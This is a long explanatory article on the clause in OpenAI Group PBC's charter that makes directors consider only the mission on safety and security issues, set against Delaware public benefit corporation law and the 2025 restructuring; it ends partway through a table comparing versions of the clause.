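# Mission precedence on safety and security in OpenAI Group PBC's charter

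## OpenAI Group PBC and the origin of the safety and security clause

OpenAI Group PBC is the Delaware company that runs the business behind ChatGPT. Its charter requires directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Companies that take money from outside investors do not normally write clauses like the Group's safety and security clause. Shareholders give up control of their money, and in return the board has to consider the value of their stock. The Group has raised enormous sums from investors, but it has told them in advance that their returns do not count in decisions about safety and security.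 These decisions can be expensive, because holding back a finished model loses revenue while rivals keep selling.

### Certificates, directors and duties

A Delaware corporation is created when its founders file a certificate of incorporation with the state. The certificate sets out the company's purpose, the kinds of shares it can issue and the rules for choosing its board, and the company must comply with it. Lawyers often call this document the charter, but the OpenAI Charter is a separate statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. The Group's certificate is 30 pages long, and the state approved it at 8:07 a.m. on 28 October 2025, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*.

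Stockholders own a corporation's shares but do not run the company. They normally elect a board of directors, which chooses the chief executive and makes or approves the biggest decisions. Because directors look after other people's interests, the law places fiduciary duties on them. They must take care over their decisions, and they must be loyal, which means not using the position for themselves. A director who breaks these duties can be taken to court. In an ordinary for-profit corporation, directors owe their loyalty to the company and its stockholders.

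A nonprofit corporation has no owners and does not distribute profits to private individuals (Latsonas, 2026, *The Punctilio of Humanity*). Its directors serve its charitable purpose. Donors and intended beneficiaries generally cannot sue to hold them to that purpose, so state attorneys general do most of the enforcement. This is how two attorneys general came to have a say in OpenAI's corporate form.

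A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit. By default, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. A provision in the Group's certificate, called the precedence clause here, removes this duty for safety and security issues but leaves it in place for all others.

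### The Foundation and the Group

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company, the Group, which develops and sells the models. The Foundation dates from 2015 and was called OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it held 26% of the Group when the restructuring closed, with roughly 27% held by Microsoft and 47% by current and former employees and other investors. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion then and close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring from the start. A 26% holder could not ordinarily pick the whole board, but the Foundation can because it alone holds the Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the Group's directors, a right to remove them and a veto over certain changes. Other stockholders' one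 power over the board is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The two boards have nearly the same members. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the Group's board, and the two directors who joined in July 2026 sit on both. Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, therefore owes his duty to the mission when he acts for the Foundation but must balance the mission with other interests when he acts for the Group. The clause is meant to align these two duties on safety and security.

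### What the LLC agreement said about profit

The clause is what remains of a much broader rule. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power it needed, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, with capped returns for investors and employees. All of them had to sign an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", according to OpenAI's announcement. A large purple box at the start of the paperwork highlighted this term.

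That subsidiary later became a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC is governed mainly by a contract among its members, the operating agreement, rather than by a corporate certificate, and the members can set the managers' duties in it more or less as they like. OpenAI did so. Its main operating agreement is not public, but the same notice appears at the top of the company agreement of Aestas (2023), a related OpenAI company. The notice informs investors that the company's duty to the mission and the principles of the OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", that the company might never make a profit, and that it has no obligation to try.

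The priority was not limited by subject, so on its face it covered pricing, hiring and partnerships as much as the release of a dangerous model.

### The plan to drop nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that it wanted to turn the LLC into a PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would take a large shareholding and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI wanted the change because rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors at that scale wanted conventional equity. It also objected that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission. Ten months later, OpenAI agreed to keep that restriction for safety and security issues.

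Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan. She later hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, supervises charities that hold assets in that state.

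In April 2025 legal scholars, Nobel laureates, former OpenAI employees and others signed an open letter asking the two attorneys general to stop the plan (Not For Private Gain, 2025). Their central worry was enforcement. Under the LLC, the directors owed a duty to the public that a state official could enforce. Under the plan, only stockholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would have strong reasons to favour profit.

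### The reversal in May 2025, and what it left out

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and that the new PBC would have the same mission. This reversed OpenAI's position on control, as Fortune (2025) reported. Taylor and Sam Altman, the chief executive, credited civic leaders and talks with the two attorneys general.

Control determines who picks the directors, but not what the directors owe. On their duties, the announcement said only that a PBC has to consider both shareholders and the mission. Ten days later, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), addressed to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the PBC's directors "must balance three interests", citing the Delaware statute. That is the ordinary default. They added that details remained to be determined, but as things stood the mission would go from outranking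 profit to being balanced against it. The letter also describes some of the pressure from investors. Many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's structure, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon.

Not For Private Gain (2025) identified the gap at once, in a second letter to the attorneys general that May. If the PBC's directors put profit ahead of the mission in a hard case, the nonprofit that appointed them could fire them. But their replacements would face the same facts under the same duty to balance, and might have to make the same choice, even knowing that they could be fired for it too. The letter's five signatories therefore argued that the priority had to be written into the certificate, in terms at least as strong as those of the LLC agreement. Directors and officers would owe their primary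 duty to the mission and the OpenAI Charter, and every other interest, including the stockholders', would come second.

One of the five was Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who wrote a book on benefit corporations. In June, he made the case to a wider audience with another signatory, Tyler Whitmer, who runs a legal advocacy group for safe science. In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) wrote that Delaware law permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose, and that directors appointed by a nonprofit are as free to do so as any others.

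Their version of the argument seems safer. A duty to balance leaves directors a lot of room, so it would probably not often force a board that cared about the mission to choose profit. But it also protects a board that cares less about the mission. The LLC agreement had left no such room, so OpenAI's critics were plainly right that, without special wording in the certificate, the move to a PBC would have weakened the mission no matter who appointed the board.

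### How the priority came back for safety decisions

By 11 September 2025 OpenAI had publicly conceded part of this. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the PBC's charter and governance would establish that safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission". "Guided by" is weak wording, because a director can be guided by the mission and still consider the share price.

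The October wording was much stricter. It requires directors to consider only the mission and explicitly excludes stockholders' pecuniary interests. The drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who proposed which words. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the provision among the commitments that Jennings secured as a condition of not objecting. Its press release describes its own negotiation and so may not be neutral, but the other parties' accounts are consistent with it. Taylor (2025), announcing the completed deal in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that OpenAI made several changes as a result of its discussions with the attorneys general. The Not For Private Gain campaigners, who still thought the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, credited the two officials with the improvement.

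Not For Private Gain's letter had asked for the mission to take priority across the whole business, as it had in the LLC. The certificate gives the mission priority only on safety and security issues. In November, the group regretted that this priority did not extend to other areas where commercial interests and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

### The two attorney general documents

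Most descriptions of the clause draw on two documents other than the certificate. The first is the California memorandum, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement dated 27 October between Bonta's office and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit. OpenAI makes a numbered list of representations about how the new structure will work, including the clause, and in return the attorney general agrees not to object, provided the information from OpenAI is accurate and complete. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

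The second is the Delaware statement, a Statement of No Objection that Jennings issued on 28 October. In it she declares that she will not oppose the restructuring, and attaches the commitments she obtained. Its sixth paragraph, which covers the clause, matches the eighth paragraph of the California memorandum almost word for word. The campaigners count 20 concessions across the two documents.

Both documents describe a provision of the certificate, and the California memorandum is dated one day before the certificate took effect. In a dispute over the clause, the duty of the Group's directors would come from the wording of Article III of the certificate, whereas the memorandum is a promise by the Foundation to California. If the certificate protected the mission less than OpenAI had represented, Bonta's office could take that up with the Foundation, but the Group's directors would still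 be bound by the text filed in Delaware. Not For Private Gain found no amendments to the certificate as of September 2026.

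## The mission as the certificate states it

Article III, headed "Public Benefit", defines that benefit as the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Foundation has the same mission, and the California Attorney General required in the memorandum that the two match.

Section 362 of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires a PBC's certificate to identify at least one "specific" public benefit. The statute defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The effect can be artistic, medical, religious, scientific or of almost any other kind. The statute has no test for whether a benefit is specific enough, and AI companies have kept theirs very general. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI and also a Delaware PBC, undertakes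 in its certificate to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", as the software developer Willison (2026) found in copies of its filings up to 2024. Unlike OpenAI's wording, which describes only a result, Anthropic's describes an activity and how the company should carry it out.

### The words of the mission

"Ensure" is a strong verb for something no company can guarantee. As Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles*, "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone." The OpenAI Charter offers a more workable reading, in which OpenAI commits to trying to build safe and beneficial AGI directly but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. On that reading, directors can serve the mission by publishing safety research, helping another laboratory or holding a model back.

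The definition of AGI comes from the OpenAI Charter and sets an economic test, outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". "Most" could be measured by tasks, jobs or wages. Much paid work is physical, so it is unclear whether a system that outperformed people at every desk job would qualify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted the mission with a looser definition of AGI, AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which a model could arguably meet while most of the economy still depended on human workers.

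Dorff and Whitmer asked OpenAI to explain in the certificate, in more detail, what makes AGI safe and what it means for AGI to benefit all of humanity, because a public filing would make those commitments durable. The filed certificate does not seem to do this. The California memorandum uses the mission's terms without defining them, and Not For Private Gain, whose November 2025 review cites the certificate, mentions no definitions in it. OpenAI's definition of AGI is in a separate document, the OpenAI Charter.

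The question is no longer remote. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman predicted in an August 2026 interview that OpenAI would have AGI, as he understands the term, running inside the company before the end of the year. A definition in the certificate could have ruled out the argument that, until AGI exists, the mission has no bearing on the harm an ordinary chatbot does. The argument is poor even without a definition, because the OpenAI Charter commits the company to avoid harmful uses of "AI or AGI" and expects AI to have broad effects on society before AGI arrives. Under the California memorandum, the SSC's chair must also receive information about the safety of both.

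"Benefits" is harder still. Fried and Reiter (2026) observe in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the goal of benefiting society is "inevitably open-ended" in a way that profit is not, and conclude that a company cannot design incentives that would make directors pursue it. A company can pay its directors in stock to make them care about profit, but there is no equivalent for humanity's welfare. In an abstract that LexBlog posted, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that when a company combines a mission this diffuse with a profit motive, there is no benchmark for testing how its directors balance the two.

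The precedence clause takes profit out of decisions about safety and security, which removes half of Goldblatt's problem, but the mission is still diffuse. Directors can sincerely believe that a fast release benefits humanity, and OpenAI already describes a good deal of its commercial expansion as a benefit to humanity. Altman wrote that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue, and building data centres around the world, follow from a belief in "universal prosperity". He also acknowledged that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some of people's freedom to use its systems for more protection against the risks, and the mission does not rank these two benefits.

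"All of humanity" makes more sense as a rule about how benefits are distributed. It cannot mean every single person, since any technology this large will put some people out of work. The OpenAI Charter supports this reading with its commitments to use any influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoid uses that unduly concentrate power. Benefiting only a narrow group would then fall short of the mission, even if the group's gains were enormous. The phrase does not settle how to treat a small chance of disaster for everyone. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research for billions of people but also carry a one in a thousand chance of helping someone start a pandemic. Two directors who both put humanity first could vote in opposite ways on whether to release it.

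### Building AGI and ensuring that it goes well

The mission does not require OpenAI to build anything. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued to the attorneys general in April 2025 that OpenAI is trying to build AGI but that building AGI is not its mission. The letter quoted Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, as saying that the true mission is for AGI to go well.

Suppose a rival laboratory with a better safety record is one year from AGI and the Group is two years away. If the Group's mission were to build AGI, its directors would have strong reason to speed up. They could cut testing time, and the rival might do the same in response. But if the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, the better choice may be to stop racing and lend the rival the Group's safety researchers. The Group could then serve its mission without building AGI itself.

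People at a company that makes its money from models can easily lose sight of the difference between building AGI and ensuring that it benefits all of humanity. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain criticized OpenAI for sometimes describing its mission as building AGI, and cited a job advertisement for an account director in national security sales. The advertisement has no legal effect on the mission, but the people who recommend releases to the board also work at OpenAI, and if they think the mission is to build AGI, they will see a delay as a setback to the mission.

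### The disappearance of "safely"

The mission does not mention safety. This became news in February 2026 because of Form 990, the tax return on which American nonprofits state their mission each year. The Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compared all of OpenAI's returns. The returns for 2022 and 2023 gave the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity". The 2024 return, which came out in November 2025, used the present wording.

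Gioino reported that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but in the texts in the article, the word appears only in those two. The returns for 2016 to 2021 referred to "safe" AI technology, mostly as something OpenAI wanted to help the world build. The change also removed "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had appeared in every return from 2016 to 2023. That removal seems to matter more to whether profit can influence safety decisions, although it has received less attention.

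Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School who first noticed the change, took it as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. He also wrote that because neither the Foundation's mission nor the Group's explicitly mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

The removal of "safely" from the mission in OpenAI's 2024 tax return is a weaker signal than it looked. OpenAI published the mission without that word in the OpenAI Charter in 2018, and six months before the restructuring, Not For Private Gain's open letter quoted the same wording from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation. For years, OpenAI described its mission one way in its tax returns and another way elsewhere, and the 2024 return brought the two into line. According to Gioino, OpenAI explained that it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve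 it primarily by attempting to build safe AGI, which made safety part of the plan and left the goal unchanged. The change also has limited legal significance because the directors' legal duties do not come from a tax return.

Ebrahim's narrower argument still holds, and the best reply to it is the precedence clause, where the certificate does mention safety. Ebrahim listed that clause and the SSC among the steps that might help to keep people safe in his full article, The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). Bonta was more confident and predicted that "safety will be prioritized", according to Claims Journal (2026). The Delaware Attorney General (2025) went further and described the mission itself as including the safe development of the technology. Her description is not the certificate's text, but it is useful evidence of how one of the officials who could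 go to court reads the mission.

The reply is only half successful. The clause requires directors to put profit aside when safety is at issue, but they must then ask what would benefit all of humanity, which is a different question from what would be safe. If the mission included "safely", a critic could say that a dangerous release fell outside it however large the benefits. Under the present wording, the directors can answer that the benefits were worth the danger. So Ebrahim is right that the boards will be harder to hold to account for safety as such, though he is probably wrong that the change in the tax return is the cause.

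### The principles in the OpenAI Charter

The OpenAI Charter does deal with safety directly. It is a short document with four principles.

- **Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI commits itself to use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. It also declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".
- **Long-term safety.** OpenAI will do the research needed to make AGI safe and encourage other developers to adopt it. The commitment to stop competing comes under this heading.
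- **Technical leadership.** OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" to deal with its effects on society.
- **Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI will work with other research and policy institutions. It expects safety and security concerns to reduce how much of its research it publishes.

These principles can conflict. A director who wanted to delay a model could cite long-term safety, and a colleague who wanted to release it could answer that the company would lose influence if it fell behind. OpenAI set an order of priority in advance on only one point.

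That point is the commitment usually called "stop and assist". OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed this commitment and the cap on shareholders' returns as two parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The restructuring abolished the cap but kept the commitment.

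The commitment to stop competing is demanding for a company that sells AI, but its conditions give OpenAI several ways to avoid it. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. The rival must also come close to building AGI "before we do", so a company that believes it is in the lead never has to stop. If Altman is right that OpenAI will have something he would call AGI by the end of 2026, at least one rival may well pass the two-year test, but OpenAI could still argue that it reached AGI first.

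### What the OpenAI Charter binds

The OpenAI Charter used to have more legal weight. The notice to investors in the old LLC placed the Charter's principles alongside the mission, ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The certificate gives only the mission that priority. According to Not For Private Gain, the stop-and-assist commitment would have to be in the certificate to bind the Group legally, and it is not there.

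The agreements with the attorneys general still contain a relevant promise. The California memorandum provides that the Group will publish the OpenAI Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". An attorney in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". If the Group broke with the principles, Bonta's office could argue that the Foundation had not kept its word. OpenAI could respond that the only firm promise is to publish, and that the rest of the sentence merely describes the document. The first reading is more natural, since the attorneys general would have had little reason to negotiate for publication alone, but the wording is loose. The memorandum also requires the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the Group can change its mission, but not before it can change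 the OpenAI Charter.

Latsonas doubts that the fiduciary duty to humanity could constrain anyone, because it is so broad. That seems right if the duty stands alone. The principles may be more useful as evidence of what OpenAI understood the mission to mean, because several are much more specific than the mission.

OpenAI has meanwhile published a different set of principles. In *Our principles*, dated 26 April 2026, Altman listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and that June OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that these five guide its work. The new list does not contain the stop-and-assist commitment. The closest it comes is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not promise that OpenAI would stop competing.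 Under adaptability, he promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but he did not explain how the five relate to the four that the Group agreed to use. OpenAI has not withdrawn the older document, which was still on its website in September 2026 with the stop-and-assist commitment intact.

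## The balancing duty of an ordinary Delaware public benefit corporation

Outside safety and security, the Group's directors have the same balancing duty as directors of any other Delaware PBC. Delaware created that duty in 2013 as a departure from the rule for ordinary corporations.

### Stockholder value in an ordinary corporation

The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to increase its value over the long run for the benefit of its stockholders. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist court for corporate disputes, held firmly to this rule in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024). James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued that because sensible investors own shares in many companies, Meta's directors should avoid decisions that raise Meta's profits but damage the economy as a whole. Judge Travis Laster dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties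 to stockholders as investors in the one company the directors run.

Laster had to accept McRitchie's allegations as true at that stage. The complaint alleged that Meta's internal reports linked heavier Instagram use to worse body image problems in one in three teenage girls, and that Mark Zuckerberg refused changes to Facebook's algorithm that would have reduced harm but also engagement. The suit still failed, because harm to outsiders is not in itself a breach of the directors' duty to Meta's stockholders.

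Laster wrote that directors can and should consider how a decision affects employees, the economy and society when they judge what will make the company valuable in the long run, since a company that becomes a "pariah" will not stay valuable. Meta's board had pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety. McRitchie complained that this looked small beside the $44 billion Meta spent buying back its own shares in 2021. Nobody in the case suggested that $5 billion was more than the law allowed.

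The limit on this freedom comes from a dispute over craigslist, the classified advertising website. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the company, and eBay owned a minority stake. After eBay launched a competing service, they adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which makes it prohibitively expensive for anyone to acquire more than a set share of a company. The plan stopped eBay from selling its stake to a single buyer. Newmark and Buckmaster told the court that they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture from a future owner who would charge for more of the site. Chancellor William Chandler cancelled the plan in *eBay v. Newmark*, which the Delaware Courts published in September 2010.

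Chandler did not object to free listings, which he regarded as a sales tactic. He wrote that judges will not normally question a rational judgement that charity, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually benefit stockholders. But Newmark and Buckmaster made no serious attempt to show that craigslist's culture would. They believed that craigslist should not try to maximise stockholders' wealth. Chandler could not accept that as a reason for the plan when another stockholder had paid millions of dollars for its shares. He also found that their real motive was to punish eBay.

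The directors of an AI company with an ordinary certificate of incorporation could therefore test a model for an extra six months, hire more security staff or turn away a risky customer, so long as they had some rational basis for thinking that this would protect the company's reputation or prevent lawsuits. Most safety spending would easily meet that standard. The directors would face legal trouble mainly if they admitted that stockholders would never get the money back.

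Stockholder value is a much worse guide when most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a laboratory worth $100 billion can earn $5 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the gain. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its stockholders' expected loss is about $1 billion, and the release makes them richer on average. Directors who applied the ordinary rule strictly would release the model. They could probably defend withholding it by citing the company's reputation, but nobody could use the directors' duties to make them withhold it.

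Economists call these costs externalities, and Laster considered them McRitchie's strongest argument. He drew on the work of Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who wants legislators to address them through strong regulation and thinks it is a mistake to pretend that directors already have a duty to do so. Lawyers also disagree about whether an ordinary company can opt out of maximizing stockholder value by agreement. Some treat it as a default that a company can adjust, and others read the craigslist decision as making it mandatory. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024) describes the answer in the Meta case as provisional. A PBC avoids most of this argument because the legislature changed its directors' duty.

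### The three interests

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter consists of sections 361 to 368. Section 362(a) adds to the usual description of a PBC by stating that it should operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". It also lists the three interests that management must balance, and section 365(a) places the same duty on the board.

The stockholders' interest is "pecuniary", meaning financial. A stockholder who wants OpenAI to be more cautious has a pecuniary interest in caution only to the extent that it affects the value of the shares. The board must also balance the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The statute does not list them, but employees and customers are obvious candidates, as are people defrauded by a criminal using the company's product. The company does not choose who belongs to this group, but it does choose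 the remaining interest, the public benefit in its certificate, which for the Group is the mission.

The mission refers to all of humanity, but what benefits humanity as a whole can harm particular people whom the Group affects. An illustrator who loses work to an image generator is materially affected even if humanity gains overall from the technology, and the default duty requires the board to consider the illustrator's interest separately from the mission.

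### What "balance" leaves open

The statute does not weight or rank these interests or set a minimum for any of them. It also does not require directors to show that a loss to one interest was proportionate to the gain to another.

Suppose a PBC has a new model ready for sale, but its safety team wants three more months of testing, which would cost $2 billion in revenue. One board might delay the model because it thought the remaining risk to the public was too great. Another might release it because customers would benefit and the company needed the money. Both boards could say they had balanced the three interests if they had considered all of them.

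The board that delays is in a better position than it would be in an ordinary corporation, because it can say openly that the delay will cost stockholders money they will not get back. If craigslist had been a PBC with free local advertising as its stated benefit, Newmark and Buckmaster could have defended their pricing in the same way, although a plan to punish eBay would still have been hard to justify. But the board that chooses the $2 billion is equally protected, which is why critics of the restructuring did not think the default duty was enough.

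A board that never considered its public benefit would not be balancing anything, and one that gave stockholders nothing year after year would be open to the same criticism. The balancing duty is probably procedural, meaning that directors must consider each interest before they decide but can still choose profit after a short, good-faith discussion.

### How the statute protects directors

Section 365(b) protects directors in two ways, first by denying outsiders a claim. Directors do not owe a duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by a chatbot may still be able to sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product, but cannot sue the directors for balancing badly. The Group's mission is meant to benefit all of humanity, but under this section nobody can enforce the balance merely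 because they are one of its intended beneficiaries.

The section also protects directors against stockholders. It treats a balancing decision as satisfying the directors' fiduciary duties if the decision was informed and disinterested and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is very easy to meet because it rules out only decisions that no sensible person would make.

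Section 365(c) relaxes the requirement that directors be disinterested. Owning the company's stock does not create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision unless it would in an ordinary corporation, where it usually does not. Laster cites a long line of Delaware decisions in which judges treated directors' shareholdings as a good sign, because directors who own stock gain when the other stockholders do. This reasoning does not carry over well to a PBC. A director with $50 million of stock has a strong personal reason to look after the stockholders' interests and no comparable reason to look after the other two interests the board must balance. The statute still lets that director vote as a disinterested person on a choice between revenue and safety.

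Section 365(c) also limits directors' personal liability. Delaware lets a company exempt its directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, which lawyers call exculpation, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. If directors have no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for this purpose, or under the rules on when a company may pay its directors' legal costs. In a PBC with the usual exculpation provision, directors without a conflict who neglected the public benefit completely would therefore probably owe no damages, though stockholders could still ask a court to block the decision. A company can give up this protection in its charter, because a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides".

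### Reports and the right to sue

At least once every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Section 366 requires four things in it:

- the objectives that the board has set
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress
- factual information, based on those standards, about how far the company has met its objectives
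- an assessment of its success

The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so it largely decides how the company is assessed. The statement goes to stockholders, and the public has no right to see it unless the certificate or bylaws provide for publication. An outside auditor is also optional. An AI company could satisfy section 366 by reporting how many people use its free product and omitting its models' safety test results, if its board had chosen objectives to match. The Group's first statement should be due by October 2027, two years after the restructuring.

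Under section 367, stockholders can sue over the balance only if together they hold at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The value of the Foundation's stake when the restructuring closed implies that the whole Group was worth about $500 billion, and a 2% holding about $10 billion. Hardly anyone outside the Group's largest investors could therefore bring a case. A stock market listing would lower the threshold to $2 million.

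That could let either side sue, whether an investor who thought the board was too generous to the mission or a safety group with a wealthy donor. The group would also have to meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf, such as having owned shares when the board made the decision, so it could not buy shares after a bad decision and then sue.

### The only decision on the duty so far

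For 13 years no court gave direct guidance on the duties of a PBC's directors, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The first decision came on 29 July 2026 and concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends money to international students. Early in 2025 MPower was about to break a promise to its lenders to keep at least $17 million in cash. Two of those lenders, which owned about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million in new financing. In return, they could convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Conversion would raise the two lenders' stake to nearly 85%.

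MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser and looked for better offers. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. The committee approved the deal without a vote, and a group holding nearly 30% of the stock sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for an alternative.

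In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders' strongest argument would have been the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, under which a board that sells control of the company must seek the best price reasonably available. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery held that PBC directors have no such duty, because pursuing price alone is inconsistent with balancing three interests. A PBC's board could therefore sell to a lower bidder that it trusted more with the company's technology. Cook left open whether judges should still examine the sale of a PBC more closely than an everyday decision, but suggested that if so, they might ask whether the directors' balancing was within a range of reasonableness.

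Cook did not have to settle this question because he could decide the case under section 365(b). The stockholders conceded that the committee was independent and that they could not show gross negligence. Cook held that to argue the committee was uninformed, they had to allege that it had failed to inform itself about all three interests, but their complaint covered only the price. He read the "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" condition as a test for waste. In Delaware, waste means that the company got essentially nothing in return for what it gave up, and MPower had received money it badly needed.

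The stockholders first argued in a later brief that the committee had not balanced anything. Cook would not let them add the argument so late, and noted that they could have used their legal right to inspect the company's records to look for evidence. He accepted that directors who "utterly failed to attempt to" balance might conceivably have acted in bad faith, but added that section 365(c) seems to exclude even that possibility if the directors had no conflict of interest.

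The decision therefore clarifies some things PBC directors do not have to do, but it gives little guidance on how they should balance competing interests. Cook never had to judge whether a board had given too much or too little weight to a public benefit. Two groups of investors were disputing the price of shares, and MPower's mission of getting foreign students into American universities played no part in the result. The ruling also comes from a single trial judge, and the Delaware Supreme Court could overrule it.

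Greco and Guarnera (2026), lawyers who advise boards, recommend in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that directors inform themselves about each of the three interests and record in their minutes that they considered them. This is sensible advice, and following it would make a later challenge harder to win. A stockholder who thought the Group had sacrificed the mission to profit, for example in its pricing, would have to overcome the evidence in those minutes and then persuade a judge to find fault with the balance itself, which no Delaware court has yet done.

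## What the directors must consider, and what they must ignore

On safety and security issues, the precedence clause replaces the balancing duty with a duty to the mission alone. The clause is in the second paragraph of Article III of the certificate. Its exact wording, which determines how strict it is, differs slightly from the summaries that the attorneys general published.

### Three versions of the text

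Article III opens with a longer version of the mission than OpenAI usually prints. The Group is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". The certificate calls this "the Mission". A separate sentence says the Group "may also" support the safe development and distribution of the technology and study its effects on society. Safe development is therefore outside the defined term, and the clause that requires directors to consider only the Mission refers them to a sentence that does not mention safety. The same two sentences are in the nonprofit's 2020 certificate, which the host read aloud in a November 2025 podcast episode, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*.

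Fried and Reiter, who study corporate governance at Harvard, quote most of the clause. The table shows their quotation beside paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum and the Delaware Department of Justice's press release.

| | Certificate | California memorandum | Delaware press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | The board acts "having considered the appropriate balance" of the factors in the paragraph before | None | None |
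| Standard | "must solely consider the Mission" | "consider only the Mission" | "consider only the mission" |
| Excluded | Stockholders' pecuniary interests "or any other interest" | The same | The same |
| Trigger | "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise" | The same | The same, plus "and its technology" |
| Liability | Protects directors and officers who comply | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

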